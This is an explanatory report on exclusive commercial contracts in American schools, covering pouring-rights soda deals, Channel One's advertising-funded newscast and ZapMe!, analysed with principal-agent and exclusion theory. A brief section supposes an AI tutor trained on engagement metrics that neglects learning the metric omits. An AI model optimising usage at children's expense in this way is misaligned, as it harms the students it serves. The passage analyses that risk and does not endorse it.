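# Exclusive commercial contracts in schools and the incentives they create for child-facing AI

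## Exclusive school contracts and how payment steers a seller

In an exclusive school contract, a school or school district lets one company, but not its rivals, supply a product or reach students in return for money, equipment or a free service. Soft drinks made these contracts familiar in the United States during the 1990s. The studies that *Food and Beverage Marketing in Schools* reviews found contracts with food or drinks companies in anywhere from 21 percent to nearly 80 percent of the schools they sampled. Companies now offer schools software and AI systems too, which raises the same question of what the payment gives each side a reason to increase.

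In 1997 the school district of Colorado Springs, Colorado, signed a ten-year pouring-rights contract, which gave one company the exclusive right to sell its drinks on school grounds. *Students for Sale*, in The Nation, reports that Coca-Cola would pay the district $8.4 million, and more if its schools sold over 70,000 cases a year. A year later John Bushey, the official in charge of the contract, wrote to the district's principals about sales. In the letter, which Harper's Magazine reprinted, he advised them to let students buy drinks throughout the day and to put the machines where students could always reach them (Bushey, 1999). Bushey described a more lenient volume target (the quantity a school must sell before it gets its full payment) than The Nation did. He said that selling 70,000 cases in at least one of the first three years would guarantee the schools' money for the other seven.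 Neither account suggests that Bushey stood to gain personally, but the district and Coca-Cola both gained when students drank more. The district's finance chief told The Nation that the letter was only meant to explain the contract, "its incentives and disincentives."

The company and the district sign an exclusive contract. Principals carry it out and receive a share, which in Colorado Springs came to $3,000 for an elementary school and $25,000 for a high school. Students use the product, and when it is a drink, they or their parents also supply most of the money, as the education professor Alex Molnar points out in *Schools Are Latest Front in Cola Wars* (Walsh, 1998). An ordinary customer who dislikes a product stops buying it, but a district official who signs for a drink or a reading program sees the price and the payment, while the effects fall on other people's children.

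The people who arrange or sign these contracts may have motives of their own. The broker behind the Colorado Springs deal reportedly took between 25 and 40 percent of each contract it arranged. University managers interviewed for *Pouring Rights Contracts Between Soda Companies and Public Universities* saw a deal with a national brand as prestigious, and one campus named a scholarship after the official who had brought in Pepsi. John Sheehan, a Colorado school board member, cast the only vote against another Coca-Cola contract. In *Why I Said No to Coca-Cola* (1999), he argued that students are a captive audience only because the public has trusted schools to educate them, and that making money from that captivity breaches the trust.

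### Four ways to gain from a school

The most direct way for a company to make money from a school contract is to sell things to students and pay the school a commission on each unit sold. Dan DeRose, the Colorado Springs broker, told Walsh that the new exclusive deals could bring a district $35 or more per student per year, against $3 or $4 under older arrangements. The company's income depends on how much students consume, and exclusivity probably strengthens that dependence. A company with no competitor in the hallway can't grow there by taking another brand's customers, so it grows only if students buy more from the machines overall.

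Advertising doesn't depend on sales at the school. Colorado Springs sold advertising packages for $1,500 to $12,000, and the most expensive covered school buses, every school building and announcements at ball games. An advertiser pays based on how many students see the message and how long or how often they see it, regardless of what they learn that day.

Under a per-student license, the school pays a fixed fee for each student with access, however much the student uses the product. An extra hour of use brings the company no direct revenue, and it lowers profit if each use costs the company money, as with AI models. The company wants to license more students and have the school renew. It also has a reason to encourage use if the school bases renewal on how many students log in.

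A company may also supply a product free, hoping to collect data about students or to win them as later customers. Soft-drink companies charged for their products but seem to have thought in a similar way. Gary Hemphill, a drinks-industry consultant, told Walsh that the chance to build brand loyalty among teenagers was probably worth more than the sales or the advertising. If so, the sales figures in a school contract understate the contract's value to the company, and a school that relies on them will have little idea what to ask for in exchange.

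Real contracts mix these. The Colorado Springs deal combined a yearly payment, a volume target and promotional events. The seller also stood to gain from any loyalty the students kept as adults.

### The multitask problem

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when someone has several duties and is paid for only some of them. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills that the tests measure. Factories that pay workers per piece have the same problem, because output goes up but quality or the care of the machines may suffer.

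Economists call the party who pays the principal and the party who does the work the agent. Suppose the agent divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The principal can measure only the first, and pays a fixed wage *β* plus a rate *α* for each unit of it. If effort is equally tiring wherever it goes, the agent chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to make this as large as possible:

*αt*₁ + *β* − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

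Here *C* is the cost of the total effort. Whatever that total is, the agent does best with *t*₂ at zero, because effort on the second task adds just as much to *C* and earns nothing. A higher rate increases total effort, but none of it goes to the unmeasured task. When the principal needs both tasks done, the best rate may therefore be zero, which leaves only a fixed wage. (This assumes that people on a fixed wage do some work anyway.) More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the agent's attention become harder to measure.

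The effect of a payment depends on who the agent is, meaning the party paid to act. In Colorado Springs the company paid the district, so the payment influenced what the school focused on. Cases sold, including bottled water, were easy to count, but nobody paid school principals when students drank tap water. Under a software license, the school pays and the company is the agent, so the concern is which parts of the product the company will neglect.

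The theory predicts the direction of a payment's influence more reliably than its strength. A critic of the Colorado Springs contract calculated that it brought in about half a percent of the district's yearly budget, which seems too little to change anyone's priorities. The money may matter more to a single school, as a science teacher in Colorado Springs suggested when he or she told The Nation that one does not turn down $20,000 a year.

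Besides offering a flat payment, an employer can assign measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, so that rewarding one kind does not draw effort away from the other. It can also forbid certain activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," and they expect to find constraints where performance is hard to assess. A school that cannot measure how a vending machine affects students' health can still switch it off during lessons.

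### Exclusivity, tying and lock-in

Competition gives a company a reason to maintain qualities that a contract can't measure and nobody pays for, because a dissatisfied school can switch to a rival. An exclusive contract removes that option while it lasts. Economists disagree about how much harm this does and whether something else makes up for it. Such contracts are generally legal in the US. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce competition law, explains that courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms in each case.

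Exclusive contracts may serve to shut out rivals. In 1987, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled how this can be profitable even though a buyer would want compensation for giving up a better offer, which the seller might seem unable to afford. In their model, the buyer can leave but owes a penalty. Suppose a school values a product at $100, its present supplier can make it for $50, and a possible rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. With no contract, the school pays about $50 if a cheaper rival appears and $100 if none does, or $75 on average. Now the supplier offers a price of $75 with a $50 penalty for buying elsewhere. The school is no worse off, but a rival must now charge $25 or less to win its business. A rival that could make the product for $30 therefore stays away, even though its cost is lower than the supplier's. If a rival does win the school, the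 supplier collects the penalty. The supplier's expected profit rises from $25 to $31.25, at the expense of the rival, which had no say in the contract.

*On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) finds that this result disappears if the school and the supplier can renegotiate the penalty once the rival arrives, but returns if the supplier can also invest in the relationship beforehand.

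Exclusion can work without penalties when there are many separate buyers, such as school districts. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) imagine a market of 100 customers in which a new company needs 15 to survive. A monopolist can keep it out by signing exclusive contracts with 86 of them, which leaves only 14. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing.

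On the other reading, exclusivity makes it worthwhile for a seller to invest in the customer. A company that trains a shop's staff does not want them to use the training to sell a competitor's goods, and a company that trains teachers has the same concern. Economists often cite this in defense of exclusive contracts, but the theory supports that defense only under certain conditions. *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments* (Segal and Whinston, 2000) found that exclusivity has no effect on an investment that is useful only between the two parties. It matters when the investment changes what the buyer could gain from dealing with someone else. On that view, exclusivity could affect a company's willingness to teach general computing skills, which are also useful with a rival's product, but not its willingness to build a feature that works only with its own product. *Exclusive contracts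 foster relationship-specific investment* (de Meza and Selvaggi, 2007) replied that exclusivity can encourage even investments that are useful only between the two parties, depending on how they bargain.

The two readings can both be true of one contract. In the model in *Exclusive Dealing* (Fumagalli, Motta and Rønde, 2009), the prospect of investment persuades the buyer to shut out a better supplier. Suppose a school values its present supplier's product at 8 and a rival's at 10, production costs nothing, and buyer and sellers are equally likely to name the price. If both suppliers compete, the school expects a net benefit of 9. Exclusivity would cut that to 4, a loss of 5, and the supplier would gain only 4, too little to compensate the school. Now suppose that the supplier, once it had exclusivity, would spend 0.375 on improvements that raise its product's value to 9.5. The school's loss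 shrinks to 4.25 and the supplier's net gain grows to 4.375. The supplier can now pay the school enough to accept exclusivity, and the school ends up with a product worth 9.5 instead of one worth 10. A company may therefore keep a better product out of a school even if it promises to invest there.

In tying, a different practice, a company supplies one product only to customers who also accept another. The FTC notes that a monopolist can use tying to gain sales in a market it does not dominate and to make it harder for rivals to compete there. The tie may be a clause in a contract, or it may be technical, so a school can face a tie that appears nowhere in its paperwork. The Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* defines technical tying as integrating what could be viewed as two products. The department withdrew that report in 2009, but the definition is still useful.

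Lock-in occurs when a school stays with a provider it would not choose afresh because switching would take too much work or money. For example, teachers would have to learn a new system and staff would have to move years of student records. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that this leads companies to make cheap or free introductory offers, as they compete hard for customers whom they can charge more later. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later high price. In most of the more realistic ones, switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off, though Klemperer concedes that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. Schools face a further problem that these models leave out, because the official who benefits from the free years may have left by the time the school has to pay.

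### Optimization targets

An optimization target is the quantity that a company's managers, or the people training an AI model, set out to increase. In a company it might be cases sold, licenses renewed or minutes of use, and it shows up in sales quotas, bonuses and the figures managers look at each week. Most companies pursue several targets at once and use judgment to balance them.

The term is more literal for an AI model. Developers score the model's answers and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score might come from people who rate the answers, a program that checks whether a sum is right, or records of whether the user kept using the model. In the last case, the target is engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes, messages, sessions or return visits.

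The company's target becomes the model's only if someone builds it in, by basing the training score on usage data, by testing two versions on students and keeping the one they use more, or by instructing the model to prolong conversations. A provider could earn money from every message and still train its model purely on correct answers. Usage can also become the model's target under a flat license, if the sales staff need high usage figures to win the renewal.

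Where someone does make the connection, the multitask problem returns and is more severe. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may still encourage curiosity out of conscience, but training an AI on a score does nothing to preserve a quality the score omits, unless that quality also raises the score. An AI tutor's developers can see within seconds whether a child has asked another question, but somebody has to set a test to find out whether the child can solve the same problem alone a month later.

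## 1989–2018: classroom television paid for by advertising

Channel One was a daily news program for American middle and high schools. Christopher Whittle, a media entrepreneur, began testing it in 1989 and offered it nationwide the next year. Each 12-minute program included two minutes of commercials. Schools received the program free because advertisers paid Whittle's company, Whittle Communications. By 1993 the program reached close to 12,000 schools and about eight million students, and neither figure changed much over the next 12 years.

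### What a school signed

Schools joined largely for the equipment. Whittle lent each one a satellite dish, two video recorders, a television for every classroom and the wiring to connect them. Consumer Reports' *Captive Kids* reported in 1995 that, in return, each school signed a three-year contract and promised to show Whittle's newscast, including its commercials, on 90 percent of school days in 80 percent of its classrooms. Teachers could use the televisions for most other purposes, but the company took them back if the school dropped the program.

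In *Dawson v. East Side Union High School Dist.* (1994), the California Court of Appeal quoted much of Whittle's standard contract. A school had to play the whole program or none of it, and only while students were in a classroom or homeroom. It had to supply attendance figures once a year on request, and Whittle could withdraw if enrollment fell by more than a quarter. The school also needed written permission to show any other news program with advertising that was made for teenagers in school. News without advertising needed no permission, so the exclusivity mainly protected Whittle's business with advertisers. Even after the contract ended, the school could not use Whittle's wiring for another company's advertising-funded programs unless Whittle agreed, so a competitor would probably have had to rewire the building.

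Yet no individual student had to watch, because the school could excuse anyone who objected. A school that stopped showing the program altogether risked losing only the equipment.

A school that showed Channel One on 90 percent of 180 school days played it 162 times a year, for a total of about 32 hours, including more than five hours of advertising. If a school day contains five and a half hours of teaching, the program took up nearly six days a year, about one of which went to commercials.

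Walsh (1993), in *Whittle To Ask To Exceed Daily Limit for Ads on Channel One*, reported that a 30-second commercial cost $157,000, or two cents per student. Four commercials on each of 194 programs a year could bring Whittle up to about $120 million in revenue, or $15 per student. Sawicky and Molnar (1998), in *The Hidden Costs Of Channel One*, put annual profit at roughly $30 million from 8.3 million students, or $3.61 each.

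The three-year term makes sense given the cost of the equipment. Primedia, which bought Channel One in 1994, valued the equipment at almost $17,000 per school. An average school had about 670 students, who would bring in about $10,000 a year if the company sold every slot at full price. At that rate, the company would need nearly two years to cover the equipment alone.

### Guaranteed exposure

Most broadcasters have to win their audience, because viewers can change the channel. Channel One's advertisers bought guaranteed exposure, meaning a school's promise that students would be present, but not necessarily watching, while the commercials played. Gary Sharp, the principal of an Oklahoma high school, told Walsh that his students stopped watching when the commercials came on, and that he would be concerned if he were a paying advertiser. When auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO),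 which works for Congress, visited schools for *Commercial Activities in Schools* (2000), some officials told them that a class only had to have the television on, and some teachers let students talk quietly.

It was hard to know how many classes did even that. Sawicky and Molnar point out that the company had a reason to exaggerate its audience to advertisers, while schools had a reason to play down the time they gave to a controversial program.

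The school had no financial reason to go beyond its promise. It got the same televisions whether it showed the program on 90 percent of days or 100 percent, whereas a school on a soft-drink commission earned more for each extra can sold. Still, The Wall Street Journal reported that some principals had helped the advertisers by handing out discount coupons to students.

Because the contract had already secured an audience, better journalism earned the company little unless schools would otherwise have canceled. The company could raise its revenue by signing more schools, charging more for each commercial or running more commercials, but the contract limited commercials to two minutes a day.

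In 1993, Whittle tried to loosen the two-minute limit on commercials. The company had not sold every slot, and it had run some programs without commercials during the Gulf War and the Los Angeles riots. To make up for this, it wanted schools to accept up to two and a half minutes on other days. It said the first 600 programs had averaged 1.85 minutes and it did not want to raise the yearly total. It had already tried the longer breaks on two days that April, after polling some principals. William Rukeyser, an official in California's education department, compared Whittle to a company mining in a national park, which would naturally try "to get a few extra tons of coal a day." The limit seems to have survived, because schools' contracts in 2000 and 2014 still provided for two minutes. Teachers could easily time the commercials themselves, which probably helped.

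### The effect on the news

The quality of the journalism was harder to check. William Hoynes, a sociologist at Vassar College, reviewed 36 episodes of the program from the winter of 1995–96, which contained 96 news items. Education Week (1997) reported his finding that only 6 percent of the coverage dealt with economic issues. This struck him because so many of the schools were in poor areas. He also found that the program glamorized its presenters and devoted a lot of airtime to itself. He thought both made students more receptive to the commercials.

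Fairness & Accuracy In Reporting, a media watchdog, published a harsher figure that year, possibly from the same analysis. It found that recent political, economic, social and cultural stories filled only 20 percent of airtime, according to Nextgov's *Commercializing the Classroom* (1999). The rest went to advertising, sports, weather, disasters and features. Mark Crispin Miller, a media scholar quoted in Benton's *Scholars Attack Channel One*, attributed this to advertising, arguing that the news existed mainly "to get us ready for the ads" and so had to avoid anything too powerful.

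Neither Hoynes nor Miller could show that guaranteed exposure caused these faults. Hoynes conceded that critics had accused ordinary network news of some of the same faults, though he thought a program that students had to watch should meet a higher standard. The California judges found the several recorded programs in evidence to be of uniformly high quality and broadly comparable to commercial news. Channel One also won a Peabody Award, a leading prize in broadcasting, for its reporting on Sudan's civil war. But one teacher told the GAO that the program had come to contain less hard news and more features, which worried him more than the commercials did. Multitask incentive theory would predict that shift, but one teacher's impression is weak evidence for it.

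### What students learned and wanted

Students did learn about current events from Channel One. Drew Tiene wrote a 27-question quiz on two weeks of programs and gave it to 303 students at schools with Channel One and 216 at schools without it. He reported the results in *Channel One* (1993), an article published by ASCD, an association of educators. Viewers answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and non-viewers 52 percent, a difference of about two questions. The difference was smaller on the main news stories, probably because students were also hearing about the collapse of Soviet communism elsewhere.

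Greenberg and Brand also studied the effects of the commercials. They chose two pairs of Michigan high schools, matched for income, racial composition, test scores and spending, and compared 373 students at the schools with Channel One to 454 at the schools without it. They report, in an account that ASCD also published, that viewers rated each of the program's five most advertised products higher than non-viewers did. When asked which brand they would buy in each of eight product categories, viewers were more likely to name one advertised on Channel One, by four percentage points on average and by nine for sneakers and mints. But the two groups did not differ in which of 12 advertised products they said they had recently bought.

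Viewers also scored higher than nonviewers on a materialism scale of 5 to 35, averaging 17.3 against 16.0. Greenberg and Brand had no scores from before the viewers began watching, so the two groups may have differed already. The same doubt applies to the brand preferences, because each group came from only two schools. A three-year study funded by Whittle might have provided better evidence, but Greenberg and Brand complained that its researchers were not allowed to examine the advertising.

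Some students misunderstood what they were watching. A ninth grader in rural Missouri, quoted in ASCD's *Manipulated Kids* (1995), thought that athletes paid for the commercials they appeared in. Austin, Chen, Pinkleton and colleagues tested whether lessons about the media would help in *Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting* (2006). They randomly assigned 240 seventh and eighth graders to a fact-based lesson, a more emotional lesson with the same content, or a control group, and questioned them afterward.

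On average the students remembered 3.5 commercials and 2.7 news stories from a week of Channel One programs. They apparently remembered more commercials because the programs contained more of them, about 32 in the week compared with 21 stories. The Taipei Times reported that students remembered 11 percent of the commercials and 13 percent of the stories, which suggests that the commercials were not more memorable than the news.

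The students also reported buying an average of 2.5 advertised products in the previous three months. The study had no comparison group of students who hadn't seen the program, so nobody can tell how many they would have bought anyway. Channel One's chief executive, Judy Harris, made much the same objection.

Both kinds of lesson made students more skeptical of advertisers and helped them remember more news than the control group. These results may be less reliable than the number of students suggests, because *Channel One and Effectiveness of Media Literacy* (Austin and Pinkleton, 2006) describes what looks like the same experiment as one that assigned 15 classes to the groups, which would leave far fewer independent comparisons. In Washington State University's *WSU health researchers consider TVs in classrooms*, Pinkleton also cautioned that lessons would not entirely remove the effects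 of advertising.

Students who liked the program learned more from it and felt more able to influence politics, but they also tended to want what they saw advertised. If liking the program caused these effects, making the newscast more appealing would have benefited both students and advertisers.

### Were the televisions worth the time?

Sawicky and Molnar estimated the cost of the class time Channel One used. They multiplied what public schools spent per student in a year by the share of teaching time the program occupied, about 3.6 percent. This gave $229 per student, or $158,000 for an average secondary school and $1.8 billion for the country. The commercials alone accounted for $300 million of the national total. They estimated that a school could have rented the same equipment Channel One provided for $4,000 a year.

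The calculation probably overstates what schools gave up. It assumes that they showed the program every day, although the contract required it on only 90 percent of days, and it treats all 12 minutes as teaching time. Some schools used homeroom, and the Salem-Keizer district in Oregon extended the school day by 12 minutes to make up for the program. Sawicky and Molnar also gave the newscast no market value, because schools could get CNN's classroom news free and without commercials. Even so, they valued the commercial minutes alone at $26,000 per school per year, more than the equipment cost to buy. No school could have turned those minutes into cash, as they acknowledge, so a school that had no money for televisions could not have used the minutes to buy them.

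Overfelt High School in San Jose, California, was one such school. Most of its students came from poor families, and few followed the news at home. Before agreeing to Channel One, the district looked at similar programs and found them costly and less suitable. It also consulted parents, and a substantial majority approved. Overfelt showed the program in a 20-minute period for discussing current events, and some teachers had students analyze the commercials. Elias Chamorro Jr., a principal in the same district, said the contract had given him 104 networked televisions, which he also used for daily bulletins.

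Tiene thought that the equipment could be worth more than the newscast, because it let any teacher show an educational video in an ordinary classroom. Of the 39 teachers he surveyed, 66 percent considered the commercials worth putting up with for the equipment and programs, and only 13 percent wanted to get rid of Channel One. Students had also already seen most of the commercials at home. Jim Ritts, the executive who handled Channel One's dealings with schools, said that without the two minutes of advertising there would be no televisions and no program. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Channel One Crusade Is Failing* cited a University of Michigan study of 156 schools, which found that students and educators liked what they saw.

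This case was strongest in poor districts. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts found that schools in high-poverty areas were disproportionately likely to show Channel One, while those in wealthy areas were the least likely to sign up. Poorer students saw more advertising in class because their schools had fewer other ways to get the equipment.

The company cited a 99 percent renewal rate as proof that schools valued the program. *Channel One Struggling in Shifting Market* (Borja, 2005) reported that 200 to 300 of nearly 12,000 schools declined to renew each year. If a third of the contracts expired each year, 5 to 8 percent of the schools that could leave did so. That share is small, but schools that left lost their televisions, so the renewal rate doesn't show how many schools stayed because they liked the news and how many stayed to keep the equipment.

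### Courts and changing terms

Bill Honig, California's superintendent of public instruction, refused to count time spent on commercials as teaching time, and in 1991 he and others sued Overfelt's district. A judge declined to ban the program but ordered the district to let students opt out, as Education Week's *California Judge Orders District To Allow Opting Out of Channel 1* (1992) reported. Two years later the California Court of Appeal agreed that districts could sign such contracts if they did not coerce students to watch the commercials. It removed the judge's detailed opt-out procedures and his power to appoint a monitor.

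North Carolina's state board of education tried to ban these contracts in 1990, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Whittle Communications* (1991) that the decision belonged to local school boards. New York kept the program out of its public schools. Elsewhere, the law added little to Whittle's standard contract, which already let students decline to watch.

The company relaxed some terms itself. *Percentages* (2003), by Obligation, a watchdog group that campaigned against Channel One, reported that many contracts no longer required a school to show the program in 80 percent of classrooms. The group argued that a school could now comply by playing it on one monitor in the library with no students watching. Metrock, the group's president, published a later version of the contract in full in *Channel One's current contract* (2014).

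| Contract | Share of school days | Where the school had to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 (Supreme Court of North Carolina) | 95 percent, at the same time each day | Throughout the school, except to students who declined |
| Early standard form (California Court of Appeal) | 90 percent | On all installed televisions |
| 1995 (Consumer Reports) | 90 percent | In 80 percent of classrooms |
| 2003 (Obligation) | 90 percent | No minimum number of classrooms |
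| 2014 (Metrock) | 90 percent | To students seated in class, with no minimum number of classrooms |

The 2014 contract required students to be seated, so a school could not comply by showing the program in an empty library. It also excluded showings before school, after school or at lunch. The company had gained power in other ways. The 1990 contract relied on the school's records of when it showed the program and how many students watched. Under the 2014 contract, the equipment was to send the company a file on its use every evening, and the company could visit the school and question students and teachers to check compliance. The company could also change any term without notice. The contract renewed automatically for another three years unless either side objected more than three months before it ended.

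The 2014 contract also barred commercials for full-sugar soft drinks, chocolate, salty snacks and most fast food. Snickers and Pepsi had been among the sponsors in 1995, so the ban changed what students saw. It may have cost the company less than it would have in the 1990s, because major food advertisers had already left.

### Why it closed

Channel One's advertisers seem to have begun leaving before its schools did. According to Borja, advertising revenue fell from $44.7 million in 2003 to $39.1 million in 2004, or about $5 per student, while the number of schools held steady. Kraft and Kellogg had withdrawn, and Primedia told shareholders that some advertisers had cut back over concern about obesity in schools. Harris also blamed the internet and the growing number of cable channels, which gave companies other ways to reach teenagers. Military recruiters, phone companies and video-game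 makers replaced some of the lost revenue.

In September 2006, campaigners wrote to the 100 leading national advertisers and 50 advertising agencies, asking them to avoid Channel One. Obligation's *What happened in 2006 that almost put Channel One out of business?* credits the letter with crippling the company, although revenue had been falling since well before that. Primedia gave up Channel One in 2007 and, according to Obligation, received nothing for it.

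The equipment was also losing its appeal. Much of it was old by 2005, and replacing it could have cost millions of dollars. A spokesman for the schools of Fairfax County, Virginia, told Borja, "We don't need the free televisions." Schools were also under growing pressure to raise test scores, which made 12 minutes a day harder to spare. These problems probably made each other worse. Advertising paid for the televisions, so as it declined, the company could replace fewer of them, and schools had less reason to stay.

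The publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt bought Channel One in 2014 and ended the broadcasts in May 2018. Eggerton's *Channel One Going Dark* quotes the campaigner Josh Golin as saying the service had been losing subscribers "in droves." In Eggerton's account, the publisher gave no reason in its announcement.

### ZapMe! and BusRadio

ZapMe!, which started in 1998, applied the same idea to computers. It gave each school up to 15 computers and a fast internet connection, and showed advertisements on the screens. Andrew Hagelshaw, who campaigned against commercialism in schools, told Nextgov that everything about it resembled Channel One, "down to the contract." ZapMe! replied that children would see the same kind of advertisements anywhere else on the internet.

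Channel One required 12 minutes of viewing a day, but ZapMe! required schools to use its computers for an average of four hours a day. ZapMe! therefore had a different incentive, since more screen time meant more room for advertising and it had no equivalent of Channel One's two-minute limit on ads. The company could also track what students did online by age, gender and the school's ZIP code, though it told the GAO that it collected only combined data and did not follow individuals. Almost 1,800 schools had the computers by April 2000, but the company abandoned the free network later that year, apparently because advertising brought in too little to pay for it.

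BusRadio played music and commercials on school buses, where students had even less chance of avoiding them. In their 2006 letters, the campaigners asked advertisers to avoid both BusRadio and Channel One. BusRadio closed in 2009, apparently short of money.

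## 1990s to 2003: soft-drink contracts that paid schools by volume

Unlike Channel One, soft-drink bottlers paid schools partly according to how much students bought.

American schools had vending machines by the late 1960s. Typically, a local bottler installed a few and gave the school a scoreboard and a small share of the revenue. In the 1990s, bottlers began offering school districts the kind of pouring-rights contracts they had already tried at universities. By 2000, about half of all districts had given a company rights to sell soft drinks. Of those districts, 79 percent received a percentage of sales, and 63 percent received extra cash or equipment once sales reached a set amount. Not all of these contracts shut out competitors. *The Problems of Pouring-Rights Contracts* (Almeling, 2003) cites a federal survey that found pouring-rights contracts in nearly a third of districts.

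### How bottlers paid schools

Most contracts combined upfront payments with payments that depended on sales. Madison, Wisconsin, signed a three-year contract worth $1.5 million. According to Walsh, this included a $100,000 signing bonus and a $515,000 advance on future sales. Such an advance is closer to a loan than a gift, because the bottler expects to recover it from later sales to students.

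The school district of North Syracuse, New York, got a larger share of its money up front. Its ten-year agreement with Coca-Cola guaranteed $1.53 million, including $900,000 on signing, according to the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle's *"Pouring Rights" Contracts* (2000). Coca-Cola would install at least 135 machines for 10,100 students, or one for every 75, and pay commission on sales above a minimum.

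*School Soda Contracts* (Pinson, 2004) examined 19 contracts from 12 Oregon districts. The districts received commissions of between 15 and 50.1 percent of what students paid, and 32 percent on average. Half of the districts had higher rates for larger, carbonated drinks. Portland received 50.1 percent on a 20-ounce soda, 35.1 percent on a 12-ounce soda, and 30.1 percent on water, juice and sports drinks. If a 20-ounce soda and a bottle of water both cost $1, the district earned 20 cents more when a student chose the soda.

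Three of the Oregon districts also guaranteed a minimum volume of sales. Hillsboro promised 420,000 cases over 12 years, or about 45 drinks per student per year, while Eugene promised 42 and Coos Bay 37. If sales fell short, the bottler could extend the contract until students had bought the rest, which would also keep competitors out for longer. *Raw Deal* (Johanson, Smith and Wootan, 2006), a review of 120 contracts from 16 states, found that under some other contracts a district that missed its sales goal might have to return part of its advance.

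In Salem-Keizer, Oregon, the bottler gave a scholarship fund 50 cents per case sold. It wrote in its proposal, which Pinson quotes, "The more they drink, the more scholarship money is earned." To raise $20,000 in the first year, students would have had to spend nearly $1 million on drinks.

Eight of the nine Oregon districts that received advances had to refund a share if they ended the contract early. At the start of 2005, Portland would have owed about $1.2 million and Tigard-Tualatin about $770,000. The refund covered only the years that the bottler would lose, so it was not strictly a penalty, but a district that had already spent the money would have had to find it elsewhere, which made it harder to leave. The Oregon contracts lasted nine years on average, so a new school board could inherit this obligation from an earlier one.

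The contracts also limited what schools could change while the agreements were in force. Only one of the 12 Oregon districts kept full control over which drinks the machines sold. Rethinking Schools' *Soda Contracts* reports that Portland had to ask Coca-Cola's permission to remove sports drinks from its middle schools and then pay a $9,000 penalty. Bottlers sometimes allowed changes that their contracts didn't require them to accept. When Tigard-Tualatin's school board voted to stop selling carbonated drinks to students during the school day, the bottler agreed without changing the payments.

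| District | Length | Value per student per year | How payment depended on sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs, Colorado | 10 years | $24 | Selling 70,000 cases in one of the first three years secured the schools' money for the next seven | Walsh; Bushey |
| Madison, Wisconsin | 3 years | $20 | About a third was an advance on future sales | Walsh |
| North Syracuse, New York | 10 years | $15 | Guaranteed, with commission on sales above a minimum | Nestle |
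| Grand Rapids, Michigan | 10 years | $30 | Guaranteed, but could nearly double with high sales | GAO |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 12 years | $19, if sales met the minimum | Mostly commission; the bottler could extend the contract if sales fell short | Pinson |

### The Colorado Springs target

The Colorado Springs district was to receive about $24 per year for each of its 33,000 students. Its target was 70,000 cases in a year, which at 24 containers per case came to 1.68 million drinks, or about 51 per student.

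Bushey called the math "really quite simple" in his 1998 letter to principals. The district had 32,439 students and 3,000 employees. He wrote that if each of them bought one Coca-Cola product every other day, sales would be double what the contract required. The target was therefore roughly one drink per person every four school days.

The Colorado Springs target was high for a district with many young children. Johanson and colleagues cite industry figures for 2004 showing that the average high school student bought 51 20-ounce bottles a year at school, the average middle school student 18 and the average elementary school student 2.4. A district with equal numbers of students in every grade would average about 21. The target was more than twice that if students bought 20-ounce bottles, and about one and a half times that by volume if they bought only 12-ounce cans. Staff purchases also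 counted, which made the target a little easier to reach.

Bushey suggested ways to close the gap. He told the principals that a high school in Pueblo had tripled its sales by putting machines on all three floors. Coca-Cola staff had surveyed the district's middle and high schools that summer and had ideas about where to add more. Principals could have as many machines as they could handle, and he asked them to tell him if they needed electrical outlets. He enclosed a calendar of promotional events. Where teachers did not allow soda in class, he suggested allowing juice, tea and water, all of which counted toward the target. The letter was partly a joke between colleagues. It opened by hoping that everything was in place for the new year "except staffing, technology, planning time, and telephones," and he signed it "The Coke Dude."

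Bushey's letter told principals that their schools' checks were ready and would be the same size as the year before. Each school's share depended on whether it was an elementary, middle or high school, but apparently not on how much it had sold. Later accounts made the incentive sound more direct. Nestle, for example, wrote that the letter announced payments to principals who sold enough soda. The principals stood to lose seven years of future payments, but only if the whole district missed its target. Because 53 schools contributed to the district's total, a principal who kept the machines off during lessons would have put little of that money at risk. This may be why the district had to appeal to principals by letter.

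A target that schools had to meet only once would also have put most of the pressure on the first three years, but the extra money that The Nation reported for higher sales would have kept some pressure on afterward. The magazine also reported that a Coca-Cola spokesman responded to the letter by saying that the company had no set policy on quotas and that each district decided how much it wanted to sell. Neither The Nation nor Nestle, both writing within the first three years, gave figures for what the schools actually sold.

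### What the contracts were worth

Districts often announced a contract's total value over many years, which made the sums look large. The GAO compared soft-drink agreements at six high schools and found that they brought in much less per student. An informal agreement in Albuquerque brought in about $3 per student per year, and an exclusive contract in Ludington, Michigan, about $5. Grand Rapids had the highest figure, a guaranteed $30.

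Pinson estimated that six Oregon districts received between $12 and $24 per student per year. Johanson and colleagues put the national average at $18.11, made up of $12.03 in commission and $6.08 in advances. These figures measure somewhat different things, although they look consistent.

The GAO's figures mix past receipts, guaranteed minimums and forecasts. Los Alamos, New Mexico, for example, expected $22 per student, but the company guaranteed only $6.50. The GAO also warned that contracts covering a single high school are hard to compare with those covering a whole district, where younger children lower the average. Pinson relied on estimated sales volumes. Johanson and colleagues had no sales records from individual schools, so for each contract they multiplied the price of a drink by the commission rate and the national average number of drinks per student. Their $12.03 therefore estimates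 what the contracts would have paid if every school had sold the national average per student.

Their average also gives a high school with 63 students the same weight as a district with 161,972. Dividing the total revenue by the total number of students gives about $16.60 per student, and the median contract brought in $15.41. A typical contract thus seems to have been worth $15 to $20 per student per year. Only 12 of the 120 contracts in *Raw Deal* paid more than $30, although Dan DeRose, the Colorado Springs broker, told Walsh a district could earn $35 or more.

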